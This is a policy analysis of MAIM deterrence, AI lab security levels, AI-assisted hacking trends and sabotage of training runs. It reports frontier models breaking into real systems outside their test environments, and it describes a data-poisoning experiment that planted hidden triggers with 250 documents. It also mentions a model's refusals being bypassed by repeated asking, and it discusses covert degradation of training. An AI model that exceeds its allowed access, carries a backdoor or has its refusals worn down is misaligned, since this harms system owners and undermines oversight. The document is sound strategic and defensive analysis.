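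Wildeford and Delaney's alternative also keeps an American victory possible, but it relies on the threat of retaliation instead of early attacks. Hardening would make Chinese sabotage less likely to work. Concealment would make it hard for China to tell how advanced the American project was and where to strike. A public promise of massive retaliation would give China a reason not to attack even if it expected to succeed. This threat has a loose precedent in the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, which declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney see an important advantage in resisting MAIM, because accepting it could lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. In his comment on their article, Khoja calls the threat of all-out retaliation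 "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising.

Everyone Harris and Harris asked, including intelligence and energy specialists, agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide. Spreading it across several sites wouldn't help, because intelligence specialists consider the communication links between sites too vulnerable. The United States might be able to hide the project's progress, but China would know that the project existed.

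### How weak are China's defences?

Any plan to disrupt Chinese AI projects depends on how well China protects them, but the American proposals cover the weaknesses of American labs in much more detail. *Lock Down the Labs* presents China as the thief, and the SL5 Task Force focuses only on protecting labs in the United States. Even Harris and Harris, whose plan requires access to Chinese projects, want better intelligence on Chinese AI progress to be a top priority, which suggests that the United States doesn't yet know enough about those projects to carry out such a plan.

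Harris and Harris also report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has taken some employees' passports because the employees know company secrets. Local officials have told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, and the company has referred potential investors to a provincial party committee for screening. They present this as evidence that Beijing takes superintelligence seriously, but it is also evidence that at least one Chinese lab is becoming harder to infiltrate.

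China may also be able to sabotage American projects in ways that a lab's own security can't block. Harris and Harris say that most of the electrical substations supplying US data centers contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors. They also expect Chinese intelligence to target a company in Taiwan that makes 70 percent of the small chips that manage servers even when the main machine is off. Vetting every employee wouldn't protect a lab from equipment that was tampered with before delivery. Harris and Harris say replacing these suppliers would take years.

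### Delaney's estimate

Delaney gives the most systematic assessment of MAIM in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the view that it should, and breaks the prediction into three claims. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and that China does the sabotaging.

Delaney's first claim, which he thinks is about 70 percent likely to be true, is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He defines that loss as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. Automated research might turn a small American lead into a decisive one, and an American superintelligence that escaped control would be just as bad for China. But many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will produce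 superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon.

Delaney next estimates a chance of about 60 percent that China would attack if it feared this, counting only attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. Such attacks could include cyberattacks, cutting cables, assassinating researchers, missile strikes and nuclear detonations high above the United States. China would have little reason to trust American promises about what would happen after the United States had won. But it would fear retaliation, and it would have no obvious moment to act because AI progress is gradual. It might also decide that it could keep up by stealing models.

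His last claim is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He thinks most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and China might agree to slow down too. Against this, American hawks might prevail, or the United States might continue its work in underground data centers. He again estimates 60 percent. Since each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true, he multiplies the figures:

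0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney therefore gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months. This result is sensitive to his judgements, since the product would be about 51 percent if each probability were 80 percent, and 12.5 percent if each were 50 percent. He points out that the claims also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

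The estimated likelihood of MAIM depends heavily on which attacks count. One reader who commented on Delaney's review was nearly certain that China would use cyberattacks and similar methods, and put the overall chance of this milder form of MAIM at about 60 percent, but doubted that China would go as far as direct strikes. Another commenter thought Delaney's first estimate was too high, because China's party leaders might find the whole idea outlandish and Chinese technology companies could always assure them that China was only slightly behind.

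Lab security affects all three of Delaney's claims. The first relies partly on American security being too weak to hide technical progress from China. In the second, China can keep up by stealing instead of attacking, and in the third, hardened data centers let the United States carry on after an attack. If American labs reached SL5, China might know less about the danger and its cyberattacks might fail more often, but it would also lose the option of theft. Some of these changes would lower Delaney's estimate, while others might raise it.

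### Two opposed lists of advice

Someone who accepts the 25 percent estimate still has to decide whether to make MAIM more likely. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. How people rank them depends on how bad they think nuclear war would be, whether they expect researchers to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how they feel about sharing the future with China. Delaney leaves that choice open and gives different advice for each preference.

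For people who prefer MAIM, he suggests that the United States not pursue SL5. China could then see more of what American labs were doing, and its cyberattacks would be more effective, so it would be less likely to use missiles. He also suggests building data centers far from cities and military sites, making China more aware of the risks of a race, and planning how to stop a rival's project. For people who prefer an American race, he suggests hardening data centers before it becomes necessary and investing in training models across many sites. They should also try to convince China that the United States doesn't intend to crush it, and commit the country to severe retaliation for sabotage.

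The advice on SL5 follows from Hendrycks and colleagues' position, but Delaney puts it more bluntly. His two lists conflict only over the highest level of security. Someone who wants MAIM and someone who wants the United States to win a race could still both support SL3, which would stop many criminals and terrorists. However, Delaney leaves lab security out of the measures he recommends to both groups, which are research on verification and on AI safety, and efforts to make the US government more aware of AI's risks.

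Some measures appeal to both sides for different reasons. Harris and Harris also want remote data centers, mainly because spies would find them harder to watch or infiltrate. The MAIM supporters Delaney describes want them because a rival could sabotage them with less loss of life. The same site could serve both purposes, so a rival couldn't tell from its location alone which policy the United States was following.

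### Advice to one state and advice to two

Harris and Harris recommend that the United States secure its own AI labs and be able to disrupt China's. Whatever its dangers, this plan is coherent as advice to one government. American and Chinese labs have different buildings, computers and staff, so the United States could in principle protect its own labs while penetrating China's.

Now suppose that an adviser in Beijing wrote the same report with the countries reversed. Both governments could follow the advice, but they couldn't both succeed. If the United States can disrupt China's projects, then China has failed to secure them. There are four possible results:

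| | China can sabotage US projects | China cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The US can sabotage China's projects** | Both are vulnerable, as MAIM requires | The American plan has succeeded |
| **The US cannot** | The Chinese plan has succeeded | Neither can stop the other from racing |

Security and sabotage can both partly succeed. Two rival states might each protect their model weights well and still leave their data centers vulnerable to missiles. They could then end up with something close to MAIM even though each had been trying to gain an advantage.

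MAIM fits only one of the four cells, so a government that wants it has to care about the security of both countries' labs. If the United States left its labs open to Chinese spies while China secured its own, the United States would be vulnerable without gaining any power to restrain China. Hendrycks and colleagues give three reasons for stopping short of superpower-proof security, but none of them depends on how well China guards its labs. The precedent they cite for limiting defences, the 1972 treaty on missile defence, bound both the United States and the Soviet Union.

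They could reply that the leading state's vulnerability matters most. As long as the United States is well ahead, China's ability to stop an American project may be enough to prevent an American monopoly, even if the United States can't do the same to China. But the country with the best chance of winning a race would then have to accept most of the vulnerability. Washington would have less reason than Beijing to agree, and Wildeford and Delaney expect that American politicians who negotiated under a Chinese threat could face accusations of weakness and of giving in to blackmail.

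## Can a lab keep out terrorists but not a rival state?

A government that wants both MAIM and nonproliferation needs its labs' security to keep out terrorists and other non-state actors while leaving rival states able to sabotage the labs. Barnett and Scher (2025) state this requirement most plainly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They call a MAIM-like situation "Threat of Sabotage" and say it largely requires security "strong enough to prevent proliferation to non-state actors" but weak enough for countries to see each other's progress and sabotage each other.

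Barnett and Scher list as an open research question whether any level of security would keep out terrorists but not a rival state. Elsewhere they ask what "the right level of security" would be, since weak security helps states spy on each other while strong security keeps models from everyone else. They have no stake in the answer, because they think mutual sabotage carries a high risk of war and would rather replace it with an agreement.

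### The condition on RAND's scale

The requirement is easier to test as an inequality. Let *D* be the strongest class of attack that a lab's defences stop. Let *N* be the strongest class that any non-state group can mount, and *S* the class of attack that a rival state must be able to carry out for MAIM to work. The lab is at a middle level if

*N* ≤ *D* < *S*

A level of security that keeps out terrorists but not a rival state exists only if *S* is greater than *N*. If terrorists can do everything the rival needs to do, any defence that stops the terrorists also stops the rival.

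RAND sorts attackers into five classes and puts well-resourced terrorists in class 3, so *N* is 3. The value of *S* depends on what the rival has to do. Crippling one known project might justify a top-priority operation, which is class 5, but watching every large project takes routine operations, which are class 4.

| Situation | *N* | *S* | Levels that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival needs only top-priority operations | 3 | 5 | SL3 or SL4 |
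| The rival also needs routine spying | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Terrorists rise one class, and the rival needs only top-priority operations | 4 | 5 | SL4 |
| Terrorists rise one class, and the rival also needs routine spying | 4 | 4 | None |

Going by RAND's 2024 report, there is a level of security that would keep out terrorists but not a rival state. But the gap between the two is only one or two steps wide, and it could close if terrorists became one step more capable. The table assumes that states' capabilities stay the same. If states improved as much as terrorists did, labs would need better security to stop either, but the gap would be as wide as before.

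The inequality also treats security as all or nothing, when in practice a defence makes success more or less likely. Suppose that each terrorist attempt on a lab has a 1 percent chance of success and that terrorists make 50 attempts a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.40

With 500 attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds rises above 99 percent. These figures are invented, and they exaggerate the danger, because an attack that has failed 50 times against the same defence will probably fail again. But terrorists could still become a bigger threat without becoming more skilled, if attempts became cheap enough for them to make many more.

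But a rival state has to work to a deadline. Barnett and Scher point out that it must detect and respond to dangerous development within the other side's "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. A state that takes two years to get inside a lab can't stop a project that finishes in one, whereas a terrorist group that wants one model can wait until it gets lucky. The deadline rules out the state's slowest operations, which lowers the effective value of *S* and narrows the gap.

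### Where labs stand

In her talk *Security* on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought that perhaps a few of the most advanced were starting on parts of SL4, and that some labs still seemed to be much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the information wasn't public.

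If she was right, most labs at that time had not reached SL3, the middle level, which RAND's scale requires to stop a well-funded terrorist group. They therefore failed to meet even the less demanding part of the condition. Lab security has probably changed since then, and someone who leads a campaign for stronger security may be inclined to see existing security as poor. Still, by her estimate, the labs' most urgent problem was reaching SL3, and a lab in May 2025 could have improved its security a good deal before a supporter of MAIM had any reason to object.

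Differences in security among labs make it harder to keep out terrorists but not a rival state. Terrorists can choose their target, so nonproliferation depends on the least secure lab that holds a dangerous model. A rival state needs to get into the leading project, which may be the best protected. Terrorists could therefore steal a model from a careless lab while the rival is unable to sabotage the leading one, even if the industry's average security were at the right level.

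The known cases don't suggest that thieves need exotic methods. Employees don't have to break in, and according to Thiergart, one Google engineer left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

Labs have also had trouble containing their own models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems outside their security tests. Most of the break-ins used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. Nobody stole weights, and a lab may guard its test environments less closely than the servers that hold its weights, so these incidents are weak evidence about theft. But they do show that four of the richest AI developers failed to control what left networks they had set up themselves.

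Thiergart says that SL5, unlike SL4 and the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together. If so, labs can go well past SL3 on their own, without anyone in government deciding whether that is good for MAIM.

### Do AI tools close the gap?

AI could narrow the gap by giving small groups skills that only states used to have. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models managed only apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023, but by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that typically require ten years of experience. Thiergart mentions that in May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. MAIM's cyberattacks depend on flaws of this kind.

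AISI also estimates how long a hacking task the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or not quite threefold a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

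Those tasks are self-contained puzzles. To see whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. A version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending that network, and AISI had built the weaknesses into it.

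AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a harder range, with stronger security and no planted route in. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to take control of the Windows systems in its research division. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

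The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168 and the median time as 15.4 hours. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. The models tested their own ideas about how the defences worked and built tools as needed, without human help.

Breaking into Zero Energy is still much easier than stealing weights from a frontier lab. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models in effect began inside the network, though without login credentials. A real attacker would first have to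 get in and then avoid or outpace the people watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Terrorists also can't easily use Astra as AISI did, because the public version has safeguards and OpenAI can monitor its customers. They would face fewer obstacles with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. So we can estimate when a frontier hacking skill will reach weaker attackers from how quickly open-weight models catch up.

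AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models by release date. In July 2026, it put that delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused to help, but the testers overcame this by asking again a few times. Haigh expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

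That forecast assumes that open-weight developers can repeat the big advances of 2026, which AISI says it can't predict from its results. Other evidence from the same month makes the gap between open-weight and frontier models look larger. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), from the joint British and American study, includes results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack. The two findings may be compatible, because a gap in scores doesn't convert directly into months. A model can match the frontier of half a year ago and still be far behind if the frontier has just advanced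 sharply.

Developers might also hold back the most dangerous skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, removed hacking-related data from the training of its next open-weight model, K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar unrestricted version. Nobody has independently verified this, and even the restricted model beat its predecessor. China has also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Both measures could widen the gap between what a rival state and terrorists can do, because the Chinese state might still get the unrestricted tools while terrorists abroad would not.

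### Do states gain as much?

The middle level will disappear only if AI helps weak attackers more than it helps states. There is some reason to expect this, since state hackers already have experts and so gain less from a model that supplies expertise. And because China's leading models are often open-weight, a criminal can download much the same model that a Chinese intelligence officer might use.

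But states have more money for computing. AISI found that models would probably keep improving on its ranges even beyond a budget of 100 million tokens per run, and that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. States can also place an agent at a supplier or tamper with equipment on its way to a data center. A language model can't do either for a small group, though it can help one write an exploit. The NCSC's annual report, as summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, says that UK infrastructure will probably face repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, most likely from Russia, China or other hostile states.

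The same report suggests that labs may be able to stop weaker attackers. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began through applications exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote access services. Closing those routes would make a lab much harder to breach for a group that depended on cheap automated attacks, but would do less against a state that could recruit an employee.

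Defenders can use AI too, although Dave Chismon, also of the NCSC, argues that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By December, Engadget was reporting that an AI-powered hack had disrupted online services at a UK government department for days. Engadget didn't name the attacker, so we can't tell from this case whether small groups or states are gaining more from AI.

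On this evidence, AI seems more likely to change which security level keeps out terrorists but not a rival state than to eliminate such a level. SL3 may stop being enough to keep out a well-funded terrorist group, perhaps as early as 2027, and labs would then have to move towards SL4 to keep the same protection. Top-priority state operations could still succeed against those defences, but the routine spying that a rival uses to find out which projects are dangerous would not.

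### Where does North Korea fit?

Barnett and Scher phrase the condition in a way that separates states from everyone else, but "Superintelligence Strategy" counts North Korea among the rogue actors. Labs therefore need to stop an attacker that has a state's hackers.

*N* has to cover North Korea as well as terrorists. If North Korea's best operations are in RAND's class 4, then *N* is already 4, even without help from AI. Labs would then need SL4, and no level would stop North Korea but still let China do its routine spying. If North Korea could mount even one class 5 operation, there would be no middle level. North Korea's true ability isn't public, but its hackers must be closer in ability to China's than terrorists are.

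One option is to deter North Korea instead of trying to keep it out. Unlike a terrorist group, it has a government and territory to lose. A lab could then stay at SL3 and rely on diplomats and the military to deter North Korea. But threats of punishment evidently haven't stopped North Korea's hackers from stealing money, and a copied model would be harder to recover.

Countries that are neither pariahs nor superpowers pose the opposite problem. Thiergart notes that other nations with strong hackers may have their own reasons to attack American labs. If security is weak enough for China to get in, any country of similar skill can get in too, whether or not its involvement would help keep the peace.

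Barnett and Scher see this difficulty and ask how AI development could be exposed to sabotage "by the right actors". They suggest studying whether countries could work together to set up the means to sabotage each other, in some acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". If that worked, a lab could have excellent security against everyone except the state given the means to sabotage it. But they offer no design, and each government would have to trust its rival not to use those means for ordinary commercial or political advantage.

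### What happens to copies that states steal?

So far, the condition covers only attacks on the lab, but nonproliferation also depends on how well each state that steals the model guards its copy.

Suppose that three states hold copies, and that each has a 5 percent chance per year of letting its copy leak to someone else. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

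or about 14 percent. Over five years it grows to 54 percent, compared with 23 percent if only one state held a copy. With a yearly risk of 1 percent per state instead of 5, the five-year figure for three states would be about 14 percent.

These risks are made up for illustration, and nobody has good data for estimating the real ones. Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves and long experience of guarding secrets. But a state that wanted to benefit widely from the model would have to put it in data centers and give engineers access, perhaps at private companies, and each step would create new chances for a leak. The leaks might also not be independent. If all three states relied on the same flawed software, they might fail together, which would put the chance of a leak in any given year below 14 percent but leave more copies loose when one happened.

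The harm from a leak depends partly on the model's age. An old model may be of little use for hacking once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. A model that can help design a pathogen could stay dangerous for much longer, because people can't patch their immune systems the way they patch software.

This is a problem for anyone who counts theft as part of MAIM, as Khoja does, because the more often rivals steal the leader's weights to keep up, the more copies there are to guard. Sabotage alone would not add copies, so supporters of MAIM have a reason to prefer it if labs can be made to resist theft but not sabotage.

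Open releases can give terrorists a comparable model without any theft. If an open-weight developer publishes a model about as capable as the lab's within four to seven months, keeping the lab's weights secret delays terrorists by only that long. AISI measured this delay only for hacking and says its results don't carry over to other skills, so the delay for biology could be longer or shorter. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing models with expert virology skills, and their case for protecting weights from terrorists depends heavily on a ban of this kind.

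### How long could the gap last?

A supporter of MAIM can reply that nobody has to design security that stops terrorists but not rival states, because security that can stop a superpower is years away. Until then, the best state hackers will still get in, however hard labs work to keep terrorists out.

In May 2025, Thiergart aimed to give labs the option of SL5 within three years, by mid-2028. The task force's later target is 2028 or 2029. Large engineering projects often run late, and some of RAND's experts doubted that any defence would hold off the best state hackers. So a superpower will probably have some way into American labs until at least 2028, and perhaps for much longer.

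If open models reach Astra's level in 2027, labs at SL3 may no longer be able to keep terrorists out, and they would have to move towards SL4 at once rather than wait for SL5. For a year or two, China would then by default still be able to cripple a project it knew about, but it could no longer routinely watch American labs.

The gap may also shrink as states carry out sabotage. Barnett and Scher suggest that each act could reveal a method, which the victim then blocks, until few or no methods are left. They think this might make the arrangement unstable in the long run. Faster patching would have a similar effect even in peacetime, because when a vendor fixes a zero-day, every intelligence service that was saving it loses it.

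The default argument no longer works once SL5 is available. A government that wanted to preserve MAIM would have to ask its labs not to adopt SL5 while they built the most valuable models in the world. It would also need some assurance that China's labs were going without it too.

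## Which kinds of sabotage does lab security block?

Asking labs to stay below SL5 helps MAIM only if SL5 would block the kinds of sabotage that rivals might use. SL5 would block most covert sabotage by hindering spies, hackers and disloyal employees, but it would do little to prevent a power cut and nothing to stop a missile. If labs became very secure, rivals would lose their least violent options first.

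### The rungs of the ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder for MAIM. The first step is espionage against a lab's internal messages, buildings and staff devices. The second is covert sabotage, which includes stealing the weights, secretly degrading a training run and making chips fail more often. The third is overt sabotage, which includes deleting code and launching cyberattacks on a data center or its power plant. The fourth is kinetic attacks, such as missile strikes, on the same data centers and power plants. The last is wider hostilities, in which a state attacks many data centers at once or threatens assets unrelated to AI.

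The ladder ranks attacks by how provocative they are rather than by what they damage. It puts stealing weights and secretly degrading training on the same rung, although the first breaches confidentiality and the second breaches integrity. The defences against them therefore overlap only in part.

### Limits on what leaves the lab

Someone who steals a frontier model has to get a very large file out of the building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore calls for hardware that caps how fast data can leave a "weight enclave", the isolated area where a lab keeps and runs its most sensitive models. The cap works even if nobody notices the thief. If *W* is the size of the file and *B* is the highest rate at which data can leave, the theft takes at least

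*T* = *W* / *B*

Transferring a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days at one megabyte per second and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. These rates are examples, since the task force hasn't yet settled on a figure.

To spoil a training run, a saboteur has to get something into the lab, and it can be small, so a cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent the attack. The cap might make it harder to learn whether the attack worked, but a short message would be enough. Spies can also work within the cap, because one megabyte holds several hundred pages of plain text, which is plenty to describe a project's purpose and progress.

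A limit on outgoing data thus comes closest to what the plan in "Superintelligence Strategy" requires, because it keeps weights away from terrorists and barely affects sabotage. But a lab can't rely on it alone. An employee could carry the weights out on a drive, and research ideas are small enough to fit within any practical limit. The limit also works only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need to take out of the enclave. To guard against theft by employees, the lab has to vet its staff and control entry and exit, which also obstructs saboteurs.

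### Keeping out hackers and insiders

At SL5, the network on which a lab develops and trains its models has no connection to the outside world. Inside the weight enclaves, computers run only code that the lab has tested and digitally signed, so researchers can't write a program and run it immediately. A foreign hacker who took over a researcher's home laptop would still have no network connection to the model. These measures block both remote theft and remote tampering, because both require access to the lab's network.

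The staff rules also hinder thieves and saboteurs equally. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and two must approve any critical operation on the weights. An employee bribed by a foreign agency would therefore need an accomplice to either copy or corrupt the weights.

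The task force doesn't claim this would keep out every foreign agent. Companies can't run the background checks that governments can, and the task force lists as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Employees also go home, carry phones and talk to people, so a rival that had lost all access to the protected network could still learn something from them about what the lab was building.

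### What a lab has to let in

An isolated lab still takes in training data and hardware, and either can bring sabotage with it.

*AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it secretly serve the attacker. An outsider can attempt either without access to the lab, by planting harmful material in public data that the lab will later collect. In one experiment by Anthropic researchers, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters.

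That experiment is better evidence for subversion than for the sabotage that MAIM requires. A model with a hidden trigger can otherwise work perfectly, but a rival that wants to stop an intelligence recursion needs the model to be bad at research. Making a model worse overall probably takes far more than a few hundred documents, and the lab would see the result in its ordinary performance tests. Someone who poisons public data also can't control whether the poisoned documents get past the lab's filters or have the intended effect. A foreign government would be unwise to rely on this method to stop a particular project by a particular date.

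Still, data is a weak point even at the highest level of security. SL5 labs would hold all outside data in a separate area until they had screened it. But the task force says the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and closing the gap will take research breakthroughs.

Hardware presents a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues mention tampering at chip factories as one way to sabotage a project, and that damage would be done before the chips reached the lab. Under the SL5 rules, labs would test a sample of chips before accepting them, and the chips would not run any built-in software that the manufacturer hadn't signed. These checks depend on the manufacturer being honest and competent. The task force also wants chip makers to guard against tampering during design and production, but a lab can only ask for this, since it can't enforce it at a factory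 in another country.

### Which measures stop which attacks?

The table rates how well five families of security measures block each kind of attack. The ratings are rough judgements that assume a lab carries out each measure roughly to the SL5 standard. "High" means that the measures close one of the attack's main routes, and "some" means that they make the attack harder or close a minor route.

| Attack | Limits on outgoing data | Isolated networks | Staff vetting | Supply-chain control | Physical protection |
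|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Some | High | Some | Some | Some |
| Theft of weights | High | High | High | Some | Some |
| Covert degrading of training | None | High | High | Some | Some |
| Cyberattack on the data center | None | High | Some | Some | Some |
| Cyberattack on the power plant | None | None | None | None | Backup power only |
| Physical attack by a small team | None | None | Some | None | High |
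| Missile strike | None | None | None | None | Deep burial only |
| Wider hostilities | None | None | None | None | None |

Most of the protection is in the first four rows of the table. A lab that did everything in the table would be hard to steal from and hard to sabotage covertly, which is why Delaney advises people who favour MAIM to oppose SL5. The power plant is different because it usually belongs to someone else. However strictly the lab isolates its own network, it can still lose power if a hacker shuts down the utility.

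The row for small teams shows that labs can prevent some physical attacks. The $20,000 attack that Harris and Harris describe belongs in that row. It exploits a weakness that is cheap to fix, so a lab that took security seriously would probably fix it.

### Does SL5 keep the lights on?

SL5 began as a defence against theft, but the task force's goals are broader. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise proposes a national program to protect AI from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. SL5 is now meant to defend against all the cyber rungs of the ladder.

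The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses much more on secrecy and tampering than on keeping a data center running. Its three physical protection controls cover visitor escorts, double doors that stop people from following someone in, and electronic emissions that could reveal secrets. The draft calls for special power equipment to prevent spies from learning anything by monitoring the power line, but it doesn't require backup power or walls that could survive an explosion. It lists how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression of different protected areas only as an open question. The Institute for Security and Technology lists five working groups, which cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff.

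The draft is incomplete, and a full version will build on existing government frameworks that may cover backup power. But the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and a building that can withstand a missile would be one of them. The draft doesn't mention such a building, which suggests that the engineers aren't trying to defend against missiles.

Some secrecy measures make a lab easier to stop. Encryption devices that "fail closed" cut the connection when they break, which prevents leaks but also stops any work that depends on the connection. Chips may erase their data when someone tampers with them, which prevents theft but could help an attacker who only wants to interrupt the work. Keeping fewer backups leaves fewer copies of a model to steal, but a lab with only one copy could lose the model in a fire.

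*AI Integrity* argues that market forces already take care of availability, since a company loses money and customers whenever its service goes down. That gives companies a good reason to prepare for ordinary failures, but a weaker one to prepare for an attack by a foreign government, which most will never experience. The incentive may also be weakest where MAIM matters most, because an AI project that does research inside the lab has no paying customers to lose in an outage. The lab would still lose research time, and in a close race that might be reason enough to prepare.

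### How much time does covert sabotage buy?

Even if a rival can get inside a lab, it may not be able to delay the lab for long. In the best-known case of covert sabotage, the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection, so isolation alone can't guarantee that attackers stay out. Public estimates suggest that the worm destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them within months. Analysts' estimates of how long the damage delayed the nuclear program range from almost no time to about two years.

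AI projects have some advantages over a centrifuge plant in recovering from sabotage. *AI Integrity* points out that developers routinely save snapshots of a model during training and record its performance at each one. If someone crudely damages the weights, performance drops suddenly, so engineers can see when it happened and return to the last good snapshot. The lab loses the work done since then and the time spent investigating, which might be days or weeks.

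A careful saboteur would do less damage at a time to avoid notice. If hidden faults cut a lab's useful output by 10 percent for a year, the lab would lose about five weeks of work. To cost the lab six months within a year, the shortest delay that Delaney counts as a success for MAIM, the saboteur would have to cut output in half. A company spending billions on chips would very likely notice a loss that large.

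The saboteur could do better by corrupting a run so that the lab discovers only at the end that months of training have produced a disappointing model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of attack, in which hackers quietly degrade the training process. It may be feasible because the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to check them against, and engineers often can't repeat a run exactly to find out what went wrong. But labs test their models along the way, and there is no public case of a state succeeding at this against a frontier lab.

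A delay also has to be long enough to matter. If a rival is 12 months behind and each successful operation delays the leader by three months, the rival needs four successes to catch up, assuming its own work goes smoothly.

An intelligence recursion makes the problem much worse. With the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration, the leader would make ten months of ordinary progress every month, and its lead over a rival working at the ordinary rate would grow by nine months. If sabotage cut the leader's output by 10 percent, the lead would still grow by eight months every month, so only an attack that stopped the project altogether would help the rival. In the situation that MAIM is mainly meant to prevent, low-level covert sabotage may therefore be too weak to keep the leader from pulling away, even if the lab's security is poor.

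Another drawback of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that the victim may not recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues value attacks that leave few signs, but they also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. A government that blames its failed training run on bad luck has no reason to think that its next one will fail. A rival could demonstrate what it can do or boast about the attack afterwards, but that would help the victim find the vulnerability.

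### Drones over the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones damaged three data centers in the Gulf that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes the company as saying that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted the power supply, and water used to put out the fires did further damage. The damaged equipment included server racks and cooling systems.

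NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* links Amazon's outages to a two-day closure of the UAE stock market and tens of thousands of stranded air passengers. Amazon didn't say at the time who launched the drones, but later reports attribute them to Iran.

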